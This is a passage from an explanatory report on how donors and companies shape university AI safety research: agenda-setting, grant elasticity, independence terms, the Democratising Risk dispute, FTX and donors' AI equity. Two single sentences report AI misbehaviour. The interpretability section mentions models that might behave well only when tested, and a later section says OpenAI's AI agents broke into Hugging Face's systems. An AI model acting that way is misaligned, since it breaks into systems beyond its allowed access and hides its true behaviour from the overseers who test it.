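A reading list with more of that earlier work would address part of the complaint, as would more teaching by faculty. One MATS graduate reported getting more people at their university interested in alignment and said an adviser there would offer a safety course the next semester.

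## How partnerships change what gets studied

An outside partner can change what a university studies in four ways. It can pay for named topics, choose which researchers to support, lead researchers to guess what it will fund next, or train newcomers. For example, a student who learns about AI risk from a club's reading list may later spend years on the questions it contained.

Partnerships change what gets studied most visibly when a funder pays for named topics, because the funder announces those topics. For example, Schmidt Sciences' 2026 safety funding was not open to proposals only on policy or ethics.

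A funder that lets researchers pick their own questions still influences the agenda by choosing whom to fund. For example, Dario Amodei was on the panel for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round and helped four winning proposals through. Nobody told those teams what to study, but the round paid for different research because he was on the panel.

Training changes what gets studied more slowly than grants do. A MATS fellow spends three months with a mentor at the start of a research career, often before settling on a subject. A fellow who later becomes a professor can pass the mentor's questions on to students without another grant.

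Researchers can change what they study because they anticipate what funders want, and this kind of influence leaves the least evidence. A researcher might read the list of topics in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, or notice which colleagues are getting grants, and adjust a project before applying for anything. One funder supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so researchers have good reason to anticipate its preferences.

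### Additional research

The Future of Life Institute's count of papers by its 2015 grantees overstates what the grants achieved, because some of those papers would probably have appeared anyway. A better measure is additional research, which is the research people do with a grant minus what they would have done without it.

Suppose a professor's lab spends $200,000 a year of its department's money on AI safety, and the professor expects to win another $100,000 a year for the subject from a public agency. A foundation then offers $500,000 a year. The professor accepts, moves the department's money to a robotics project and doesn't apply to the agency.

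| Source of the lab's safety money (illustrative) | With the grant | Without the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $500,000 | $0 |
| Department | $0 | $200,000 |
| Public agency | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $300,000 |

The foundation pays for $500,000 of safety research, but only $200,000 of it (40%) is additional. The other $300,000 replaces money from other sources. In effect, the foundation has also paid for $200,000 of robotics. The agency still has its $100,000 and will give it to somebody else. If that person also studies AI safety, the field gains $300,000 of research, although the lab gains only $200,000.

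If a professor uses a grant to hire someone who would otherwise have worked on AI safety at another university, the field gains little from the hire. But a grant can also lead to more additional research than it pays for, for example by supporting a doctoral student who stays in the field for decades.

A grant should displace less money from other funders when few of them want to support the subject. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, so early grants, such as the one that launched Russell's center at Berkeley, probably displaced little public money. A similar grant today could displace more, because the British government, several foundations and OpenAI now jointly fund this research.

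Researchers who study funding cannot observe what a lab would have done without its grant, so they estimate it from similar scientists who did not get the money or from how scientists respond when a funder offers more.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) stud

ies how far scientists will change direction in exchange for money. It uses data from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research funder, which runs two kinds of grant competition. In open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything related to health. In targeted ones, the agency sets money aside for a topic it has chosen, often because it has few active grants on that topic.

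If scientists could switch topics effortlessly, they would enter whichever competition paid better until the expected rewards were equal. A lasting gap therefore suggests that switching is difficult. Targeted grants were larger than open ones by about 8 to 22 percent, depending on the comparison.

Myers also looked at who entered the targeted competitions. He measured how closely each call resembled a scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that rates two documents as similar when both often mention the same rare topics. Across more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, the average chance that the scientist applied was about 1 in 1,800. Because a large amount of funding also attracts competitors, which can discourage scientists from applying, he estimated how many competitors each scientist would have expected and adjusted for that.

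Myers found that, on a common scale, a funding call's similarity to scientists' past work affected their decision to apply roughly three to nine times as much as the amount of money available. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call therefore draws most of its applicants from scientists whose past work is very close to its topic.

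Myers's main result is that it takes about four times the expected grant funding to move a scientist's topic by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a modest move. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* illustrates this with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Three possible next projects, all of which would be familiar to a virologist, together span two standard deviations: a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

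Myers also estimated how much research the grants produced and found that targeted calls may more than recover their extra cost, because they attract more productive scientists. However, the agency uses targeted calls partly for neglected subjects, which scientists may like less, so some of the money counted as a switching cost might compensate them for working on a dull topic rather than for changing direction.

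The exact figure probably doesn't apply to AI. Medical scientists often need pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000 each, whereas many AI researchers can change topics and keep using the same computers. They still have to learn a new literature and give up some of the advantage of their past work. Many of the Future of Life Institute's first grants were small, so they were more likely to support people already interested in safety than to draw established researchers away from distant subjects.

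The findings also give funders a reason to focus on newcomers, who have no established specialty to give up. MATS can support a summer fellow for a tiny fraction of Myers' $1 million a year. The comparison is loose, because a fellow at first produces much less research than an established scientist and may leave the field. But if scientists are as reluctant to change topics as Myers found, a newcomer's first subject could influence decades of work. Training could then be the most powerful of the four routes, and its mistakes would take the longest to correct.

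### How calls influence people who don't win

A call for proposals can change the work of researchers who never receive a grant from it. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 targeted calls that a Swedish research foundation issued between 2011 and 2018. They used software to measure how closely scientists' papers resembled the text of each call. They compared winners, unsuccessful applicants and similar scientists who had not applied, matching them partly on how closely their work had resembled the call in each of the previous five years.

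Mancuso and Broström found that in the five years after a funding call, applicants shifted their research toward its topic by 12.3 percent of a standard deviation more than non-applicants did. Unsuccessful applicants shifted almost as much, by 11.6 percent. The difference between successful and unsuccessful applicants was not significant, and successful applicants did not publish significantly more papers.

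Their explanation is that writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators that they keep even if the funder turns them down. Many can then find money elsewhere. Applicants whose proposals reached outside review shifted slightly more toward the topic than those the foundation rejected early, which fits this explanation if the better proposals took more work. But some applicants may already have been moving toward the topic. Matching on published papers cannot rule this out, because a scientist's next project may exist only as a plan or an unfinished draft.

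The shift was also small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. But the study may miss some anticipation, because a scientist who adjusted to the call without applying would count as a non-applicant.

These results conflict at least partly with Myers'. Mancuso and Broström report that he found winners of targeted American grants moved toward the topic more than losers did, but that the difference faded after about five years. The two studies covered different countries and fields and measured similarity differently. Neither result suggests that a single grant permanently changes an established scientist's research direction.

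Comparing teams that won grants with teams that didn't could miss much of a grant round's effect on AI safety research. The Future of Life Institute turned down more than 250 teams in 2015. If even a few of them developed their ideas with other funding, the round led to research that the institute didn't pay for. Coefficient Giving might also influence computer science departments that have received none of its grants.

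Proposals are also an unreliable guide to what people end up studying. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European and American health programs using both project descriptions and the resulting papers. It finds that funding priorities clearly reshaped the funded projects but had a more moderate effect on the published research. This may be because applicants change how they describe their work more readily than they change the work itself.

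Researchers can depart from a funded plan without acting in bad faith. *Why researchers change direction*, a Research on Research Institute piece that draws on interviews with 21 biomedical scientists, reports that changes of direction between grant and publication are common and can follow from a lucky discovery, a failed experiment or curiosity. A funder who held grantees strictly to their original plans might get more research on the chosen topic but would lose some of the discoveries.

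### When other funders set the agenda

Funders other than mission-driven donors also pull researchers away from what they would otherwise study. In its early years, the Future of Humanity Institute wanted to work on the largest questions about humanity's future, but it had little unrestricted money and had to take whatever funding was available.

The institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The Oxford team studied ways to improve people's mental abilities. Sandberg writes that the institute tried to produce the required "deliverables" while leaving room for the questions it cared about most. It published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but he concedes that a fair amount of this work may have been done to satisfy grants. Some people also worried that the range of topics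 showed a lack of focus. In a comment Sandberg quotes, one writer blamed the shortage of unrestricted funds, which meant that "we have to chase academic funding pots", and feared that private donors would then hold the less relevant work against the institute.

Enhancement became one of the institute's three main interests, and some of its researchers might well have studied it without the European money that funded ENHANCE. The institute reduced its work on the topic only around 2010, when other risks began to look more important.

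The insurance project for Amlin, which Sandberg considered a poor fit, is a clearer case. Without Amlin's money, the institute would probably not have spent years on insurers' catastrophe models. From the insurer's point of view, the research was useful and mostly would not have happened otherwise, but the institute would have preferred to spend the time on something else. Open Philanthropy later offered money with fewer conditions, which let the institute work more closely to its own priorities.

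Advocacy groups can also change what universities study without funding the research themselves, by influencing how public money is spent. Members of Congress regularly ask the National Institutes of Health to study particular diseases. Myers cites research by Hegde and Sampat, who found that these diseases often appear in the agency's targeted grants and that lobbying by disease advocacy groups is a major influence on what Congress requests. The effect is diluted because agency staff usually write broader calls for proposals. After the Zika outbreak, for example, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the agency included a Zika vaccine in a call that covered many other dangerous microbes.

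Companies can have a similar influence on their own researchers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication. The employee said this affected which projects people started, since few want to spend months on something they may not be able to publish. Companies also control access to the newest models, and David Krueger said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study them. A university lab may therefore choose its questions based partly on which models it can use.

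The realistic alternative to a donor-funded agenda is usually one influenced by other funders, so it is misleading to compare the donor's agenda with one that scientists would choose in complete freedom. A donor can still make the agenda worse, particularly if most of a field depends on its money. A medical researcher who dislikes one targeted call can enter an open competition, but researchers in a field that depends on one donor may have few alternatives.

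### Did funding separate safety from ethics?

Separate funders could also help explain why AI safety and AI ethics researchers so rarely work together. In the most detailed map of this divide, Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stayed within one group. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the matches. Of the papers they kept, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched keywords from both lists.

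Among collaborations that involved a safety author, 73.5 percent were with another safety author. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. If every collaboration falls within safety, within ethics or between the two, these figures give exactly the study's overall figure of 83.1 percent of collaborations within one field. On that basis, random pairing would have kept about half of collaborations within one field, so the separation is large. But this count has no separate category for the many authors who work in both.

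Other measurements show a smaller gap. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics authors through a chain of no more than five collaborations, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random. They also warn that links between the camps depend heavily on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors account for 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence seems to come from how AI researchers collaborate in general, not from the divide between safety and ethics.

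None of this shows that funding caused the split. Roytburg and Miller suggest that separate funding, conferences and departments help sustain it, but they had no data on grants. Donors may have drawn the camps apart by funding them separately. It is equally possible that researchers who already disagreed looked for different donors. Differences in training and methods could produce much of the separation on their own, since a researcher who proves theorems about learning algorithms has few obvious reasons to write a paper with one who interviews welfare claimants.

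The timing is also a problem because the data contain no period before large donors arrived. The papers date from 2020 onward, but Open Philanthropy had funded Russell's center in 2016, and the donors behind the MIT and Harvard initiative announced their fund in 2017. A better test would match authors to grant records and check whether they stopped working with the other camp after their first safety or ethics grant. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round at least shows that a single funder can pay for both kinds of research.

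### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, for instance which parts of a neural network store a fact or carry out a step in a calculation. It has become one of the most popular subjects among people entering AI safety, and some researchers think funders are partly to blame.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He objects to how people in the field have divided their effort, not to the amount of money AI risk attracts.

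Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a different criticism in 2024, joking that professors took up interpretability for the students, grants and free pizza. In this account, professors anticipate what students want as well as what funders want. But Saphra studies interpretability herself, and language-processing researchers mainly complain that newcomers ignore earlier work, not that the subject is worthless.

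That complaint also supports the defense, because newcomers can only reinvent methods that already exist. Language researchers must therefore have found the inside of a model worth studying before the recent surge. The scientific case does not depend on extinction risk, either. People use these models every day without knowing in much detail how they produce their answers, and a researcher can record any signal inside a model, change it and run the model again, which a neuroscientist cannot do with a living brain. The methods may also be useful well outside AI safety. Roytburg and Miller recommend them for the detailed audits that AI ethics researchers want. For safety, the methods are attractive mainly because a model might behave well only when it is being tested, and researchers could detect this from its internal workings when they cannot from its answers.

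These arguments are good reasons to study the subject, but they don't show how many people should study it. A worthwhile topic can still get too much of a field's money, particularly if a small group of funders, mentors and employers all like it. To show that funders had inflated interpretability research, Hendrycks would need to estimate how much of it would have been done without them. Counting papers or applicants would not be enough, because the models became much more important over the same period, which alone would have drawn more people to study them.

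Myers' findings suggest that researchers who already studied the inside of language models could take up mechanistic interpretability, which was close to their work, much more easily than, say, the regulation of AI companies. Some of the apparent growth may therefore be existing research under a more fundable name. If so, funders have changed the agenda less than the growth suggests and paid for less additional research than they think.

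Transformer reported that Google DeepMind has since effectively pulled back from some of its own mechanistic interpretability work. This suggests some doubt about the approach, because the company has ample money to continue, though companies may also drop research for reasons that have little to do with its scientific value. The response of university labs would be more informative if donors also lost interest. If the labs kept working on interpretability with ordinary research money, that would be good evidence that the subject never depended on its backers.

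## How independent the research is from its funders

A donor can influence what a university studies without influencing what its researchers conclude. Researchers at a center funded to study AI safety, for example, may still find that a risk is smaller than the donor believes. Their freedom to say so depends on a few decisions, and outsiders can check at least some of them.

### Six decisions and who makes them

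Stanford's published research policies define a gift as something of value from a donor who expects little in return beyond recognition and its use for the agreed purpose. The donor may restrict the gift to a subject such as AI safety, but cannot require a particular product and usually gets only periodic reports. A sponsor who wants more needs a research contract. Even under a contract, Stanford lets the sponsor delay a publication by at most 90 days, to comment or to protect a patent, and only if the university has no reason to expect an attempt to suppress or rewrite the work.

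Few gift agreements settle every question this clearly. The same six decisions come up in most of them.

| Decision | Terms that protect independence | Terms that give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the director | The university appoints through its usual process | The donor sits on the selection committee or can veto a candidate |
| Choosing topics | The agreement names a broad subject and researchers pick the questions | The donor approves each project |
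| Hiring staff | Academics judge the applicants | Payments depend on hiring people the donor prefers |
| Publishing | Researchers need no permission, or wait for a short fixed period | The donor can delay a paper indefinitely or demand changes |
| Renewing the grant | Both sides agree on the criteria and dates in advance, with a final year of money if the donor leaves | The donor can stop paying at any time without a reason |
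| Disclosure | The university publishes the agreement and the amount | The terms or the donor's name stay secret |

The wording of funding agreements can affect academic independence, as a case outside AI shows. In 2018 George Mason University in Virginia released old agreements that had given donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, a role in choosing or evaluating professors whose posts they paid for. The university's president conceded that some of the agreements fell short of standards of academic independence.

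A 2006 gift to Yale for a program in grand strategy provided for an outside board to advise on appointments. For years, Yale did not set up the board. Then a professor who taught in the program published an article critical of Donald Trump, a donor complained, and the university began setting up a board with members the donors wanted. The program's director, the historian Beverly Gage, resigned in 2021, and Yale's president apologized for the pressure from donors. An unused clause can therefore still threaten a program's independence, because a donor may invoke it when a disagreement arises.

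For most centers that study AI risk, outsiders can see the size and purpose of a grant but not the full agreement. For instance, they know that the Future of Life Institute paid for a director at the Cambridge center on existential risk, but not whether the institute had any say in who got the job. In New York, the main donor also chairs the board of the computing project that the new Binghamton center needs. Those two roles are at least public, so people can watch for problems.

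A well-drafted agreement can protect most of these decisions. Renewal is the exception, since no university can make a donor pay a second time.

### When one donor pays most of the bills

Suppose a center spends $3 million a year and has $1.05 million in savings it can spend on anything. Its largest donor leaves, nobody replaces the money, and costs stay the same. The number of months the center can continue is its savings divided by its monthly shortfall.

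| Largest donor's share of the budget | Monthly shortfall | Months until the savings run out |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $175,000 | 6 |
| 40% | $100,000 | 10.5 |
| 20% | $50,000 | 21 |

A director in the top row would have only six months before the money ran out, enough time to apply to perhaps one or two grant rounds like the Future of Life Institute's in 2015, which took almost four months from the first deadline to the decisions. Cutting the center's spending to $2 million a year would make the money last about eleven and a half months, but the director may be unable to cut that fast if staff have fixed contracts and students are halfway through their doctorates. Many real centers would also do worse than the table suggests, because much of their savings would be restricted to particular projects.

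The calculation shows why the donor might influence people without trying to, though it is not evidence of whether the donor wants to. A director with six months of savings will think carefully before publishing something the main funder could dislike, even if the funder would in fact welcome it.

GiveWell, an organization close to this field, caps the support it accepts from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures for its operations at 20 percent of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). It can follow this rule because it has many other donors. A university center for AI safety would find it much harder, since a single funder provides more than half of the field's philanthropic money, and a strict cap might mean doing less research.

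### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

The best-documented dispute about funders' influence on this field concerns *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer, then a student at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge center on existential risk. They argued that existing methods for studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They mainly criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach, which judges risks partly by whether they would prevent a very large, technologically advanced future. Because people disagree about whether such a future is desirable and which dangers are worth accepting to reach it, Cremer and Kemp wanted more kinds of people to take part in these decisions.

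In a forum post about the paper's reception, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They had shown drafts to more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they sought out as likely to disagree. Some reviewers argued respectfully and improved the paper. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalled that some had thought the authors' institutions might disappear as a result.

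However, Cremer did not accuse any funder of making a threat. She wrote of the fears about funding, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

Several funders replied in the discussion. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, apologized for what the authors had gone through and offered to help fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. One grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against the authors or their institutions when making any decision. Another wrote that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said the organization was interested in funding critiques.

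These replies are good evidence of what the funders wanted people to believe, and probably of what they believed themselves. They are weaker evidence of what researchers could safely do, because a grantmaker can be sincere and still find critical work less impressive than work that starts from familiar assumptions. Kemp remained affiliated with the Cambridge center, so the worst predictions did not come true for him.

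Some people criticized the paper for reasons unrelated to funding. One commenter thought it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, particularly the case for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions, and that reviewers had demanded far more proof from it than from papers closer to the usual view. She said that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge colleague of Kemp's, had called a draft polemical. He wrote in the discussion that he had not read the final version but expected it had improved greatly.

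Émile Torres, by then a fierce critic of longtermism, later revealed having helped write an early draft of the paper. Some commenters thought Cremer and Kemp should have disclosed this, and one suggested that Torres's reputation might explain the hostility. Cremer replied that the reactions she had described came from people who didn't know Torres had been involved, and that she and Kemp had rewritten the paper after parting with Torres over its tone and content. Readers have only Cremer's account of who knew about Torres, but if that account is accurate, Torres's role cannot explain much of the hostility.

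Three different things could make a donor-funded field look too agreeable, and they need different evidence.

A funder interferes when it uses its position to change a decision. Emails, contracts and witnesses can prove interference, as they did at Yale. No comparable evidence has become public about the main donors to the Cambridge, Berkeley or Georgetown centers. The closest example in Cremer's essay is a private message from someone who claimed to have criticized the system and been judged "a troublemaker that should not be funded". Nobody can check this anonymous claim without knowing which grant and decision it refers to.

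Cremer's account is fairly strong evidence that some researchers censor themselves because they expect to be punished for speaking up. She received about a dozen private messages from people who thanked her for speaking up or admitted that they had been afraid to. But these people chose to write to her, so their messages do not show how common the fear was. An anonymous survey of everyone in the field would be a better measure. Funders' promises can reduce self-censorship only if researchers believe them.

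A funder can end up with like-minded researchers even when nobody is threatened and everyone says what they think, because it supports people whose reasoning it finds convincing and they hire others with similar views. Commenters on Cremer's post disagreed about whether this is a problem. One said that an animal rights foundation is surely allowed to prefer applicants who care about animals. Another replied that funders might start by requiring one shared assumption and end up rewarding agreement with their conclusions. Several agreed that a funder should not have to pay for bad work, but that it is very hard to tell bad work from work one disagrees with.

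Outsiders could test whether a funder favors researchers who share its views by comparing the conclusions of those it funded with the conclusions of applicants it narrowly rejected. Funders rarely publish their rejections, so outsiders usually cannot make this comparison. Peer review by people from outside the field would also help, which is one reason that hosting the research at a university may be worth the paperwork.

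Cremer proposed larger changes to MacAskill in early 2022. She wanted the effective altruism movement to report conflicts of interest, reward whistleblowers, rely less on its own donors and let more people decide on grants. She wrote that none of this happened, though effective altruists did hold an essay contest for criticism. Some commenters asked how anyone would break up a private foundation, or how a wider group of voters would judge technical proposals. Those difficulties are real, but they do not apply to reporting conflicts of interest, which would have taken little effort.

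### What the collapse of FTX did to grants

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had opened that February and by September had reported about $160 million in grants and commitments, with AI safety among its priorities. Crary (2023) noted that the fund had promised $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy. William MacAskill, an adviser to the Future Fund, also advised Longview and had helped found the Centre.

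The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its promises. Recipients would not receive the rest of their money and might have to return what they already had. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company try to recover some payments made in the previous two years, because the money may belong to creditors. The center in the example, with $1.05 million in savings, would have enough left for about three months if it lost the donor that provides 70 percent of its funding and had to repay $500,000.

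Stanford had received roughly $5.5 million from FTX and related donors, mostly for pandemic research, and said in 2023 that it would return all of it. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Donors seldom mention that a university host is better able to repay gifts. Stanford could draw on a budget of several billion dollars, whereas a small nonprofit that had already spent the money on salaries might have had to close.

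It is unclear how many university projects stopped after FTX collapsed. Many of the FTX Future Fund's grants had gone to individuals and small groups, and its public list did not show how much each had received before the collapse. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, which probably saved some projects but left them relying on the one large funder that remained. The Future Fund had also announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views about AI, and Open Philanthropy later ran a similar contest with $225,000 in prizes.

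Concentrated funding may also have discouraged warnings about Bankman-Fried. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, wrote afterward that in 2018 he had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried misleading people, though nothing as bad as what later emerged. He felt vaguely nervous but saw no clear reason to act. He added that, without strong evidence of misconduct, it would have looked "strangely territorial" for one of the two major funders to tell grantees to avoid the other. That worry was reasonable for a funder, but it meant that grantees could not count on the best-informed people in their field to warn them. University gift committees, which are supposed to examine donors, therefore had reason to do their own checks.

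FTX bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic. Its bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. If FTX had survived, a large funder of AI safety research would have owned a substantial part of a company that such research examines.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Other donors already had financial stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, the Cambridge center's first funder, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Press reports in 2025 said that Moskovitz had moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle. He would then not profit personally, but the amount he can give away would still depend on Anthropic's value. Most of his fortune comes from Facebook, now Meta, which also develops advanced AI.

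Some conflicts involve families. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has disclosed that she owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI. He has declined to give the exact amounts. Her pledge to give 80 percent of the Anthropic shares to charity is not legally binding, and she has pledged none of the OpenAI shares. He accepted that the conflict might affect his views but objected to people assuming that he agreed with Anthropic on any particular issue because of his marriage. His objection is fair, because a disclosed conflict is a reason to examine an argument more closely but doesn't settle whether it is right.

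The sums are now much larger. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. The foundation that controls OpenAI holds 26 percent of that company, a stake that *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued at about $130 billion.

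Nobody knows how much of this will go to universities or to AI safety. Anthropic says it will continue to do much of its safety research inside the company, and it has named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of the fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that wealth from leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, similarly projects about $40 billion.

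Stan concludes from Berger's projection that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations." A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. If donors' wealth comes from AI shares, the budget for such scrutiny could shrink whenever those shares fall. One group that does this work is Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee. OpenAI brought it in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

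One of the two worries in this argument is that a crash would leave too little money, which seems unlikely. A 20 percent fall from the listing price would cut the combined value of Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges by about $37 billion, leaving almost $150 billion. The main AI safety funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025. Even after a much larger fall, the donors could still pay for today's research many times over if they kept their pledges and wanted to fund it.

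The other worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that a researcher who finds a serious flaw in Anthropic's models may reduce the wealth of the people who pay for the research. A single grantee is unlikely to move the share price much, but a donor choosing between a project that tests the company's claims and one that helps it build safer products has a financial reason to prefer the second. Having hundreds of newly rich employees as donors would reduce the field's reliance on Coefficient Giving, but they would all have this same incentive because they would own the same shares. Selling those shares early and investing elsewhere would remove most of the problem.

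Anthropic's fund raises a more basic question about control because, Olson reports, it will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. A university that accepted the fund's money to study Anthropic's models would still need answers about all six decisions in the table, as it would with any other company grant.

Coefficient Giving has answered part of the criticism. It sometimes invests in for-profit AI safety or biosecurity companies and could gain if they succeeded. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the funder will now normally donate any shares it gets from these investments directly to that charity, which distributes mosquito nets. The stated aim is to keep the funder's AI policy work "credibly independent", so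 that neither the funder nor Good Ventures holds a financial interest in the companies it funds.

The arrangement is better than a promise to ignore the shares, because outsiders can check whether the transfer happened. However, it covers only the shares that Coefficient Giving receives as a funder, not its donors' other holdings. Coefficient Giving has also supported the malaria charity for 15 years and made its largest grant to date to it in August. If the shares became very valuable, the charity might need less from Coefficient Giving, which could then spend the difference on something else. This leaves Coefficient Giving with a slight financial incentive, though a much weaker one than if it owned the shares.

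### How company funding compares

Universities have long relied on money from technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for health research, which from the 1950s onward was meant to make the industry look responsible and to cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease. They checked the public CVs and web pages of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to see who had received money from large technology companies.

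Of the 149 people whose funding sources could be identified, 77, or 52 percent, had received funding directly from companies. Including past jobs at these companies and company support during graduate school raised the share to 84 percent. This broader count included 32 of the 33 people who had published on AI ethics or fairness.

These figures measure how common the ties were, but not whether they influenced anyone's conclusions. A small student fellowship long ago counts the same as a large current grant. The percentages also leave out everyone whose funding the authors could not determine. The 77 faculty found to have received direct funding were only 29 percent of all those examined, though the true share could be much higher. The tobacco comparison is more useful as a warning about how an industry can buy goodwill than as a description of computer science, where companies often pay for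 research because they want to use it.

Mission-driven funders have disclosed their support for academics better than companies have. Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute publish many of their grants, so readers can often look up whether a foundation supports a professor's work on AI safety. Abdalla and Abdalla had to search individual CVs for company money and still found no record for over 40 percent of the faculty.

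A company's interests are usually easier to recognize than a foundation's or a donor's. Readers know that a chipmaker wants to sell chips, but they may not know that a foundation's staff share a particular view of how AI will develop, or that a donor owns AI shares. A foundation's good intentions can also make people less inclined to ask about its interests.

In October 2026, Nvidia donated $250 million worth of computing power for the stated purpose of safety and security research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Carrillo names the recipients as Imperial College London and two research laboratories, one of them founded by Imperial, Oxford and University College London. Researchers will use the computing power through Nvidia's partner cloud companies in Britain.

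The donated computing power could be very useful, but the universities will need other money for salaries and student fees. The gift also favors projects that need a lot of computing over work such as a study of whether governments should limit chip sales. Nvidia would gain if researchers made AI agents safe enough for more businesses to use, and it would lose if they persuaded governments to slow AI development. The researchers may be free to reach either conclusion, but Imperial has not said which projects or departments will use the computing power, so outsiders cannot yet tell who will choose the topics.

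## Standing among scientists

A research center can be free of its funder's influence and still fail to persuade other scientists that its subject is real. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explained in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they polled experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people worried about superintelligent AI while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which AI researchers from around the world contributed, suggests that attitudes have changed a lot. The contributors disagreed about which research should come first, but agreed that managing AI's risks still requires critical scientific progress.

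### How a university lends standing

Scientists cannot read every paper in their field, so they judge papers partly by who wrote them. A reader who sees an Oxford or Berkeley address can infer that other academics examined the author's earlier work before hiring them. That is weak evidence about the paper itself, and institutional names may influence people less than expected. AI Impacts, a nonprofit project that surveys AI researchers, has tried different logos and affiliations on its invitations, and its *FAQ* reports that response rates were similar. However, answering an email is a much smaller favor than hiring or citing somebody.

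Peer reviewers at the main machine learning conferences usually do not see the authors' names, so a university address should not affect their decision. Universities help earlier, by teaching people to write papers that such reviewers will accept. According to Transformer, David Krueger wrote in 2023 that AI safety researchers outside academia commonly gave him three reasons for avoiding these conferences, one of which was "We don't know how to write ML papers." Doctoral students learn to write them as part of their degree.

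Sandberg writes that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science to AI safety. Partly in response, and partly out of interest, members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute began to attend and publish at AI conferences regularly. He credits this with helping to make technical AI safety a credible field. Sandberg is hardly a neutral source, and he offers no measure of what the practitioners thought afterward. But his explanation is plausible, because a sceptical reviewer could judge a specific result about a learning algorithm without accepting any forecast about superintelligence. However, this approach favors questions that fit into a conference paper.

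Senior scientists can lend AI risk research the standing they earned elsewhere. When Stuart Russell took up AI safety, students could say that the co-author of their textbook considered it important. A professor of his rank also writes references and helps decide whom to hire. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who took up the subject later, were even more famous and did not need a donor-funded center to be heard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) names both among those who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization.

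Doctoral students spread a subject more slowly but to more places. The Oxford institute's scholarships went to students in subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Each student needed a supervisor, who then had a reason to read some of this work.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

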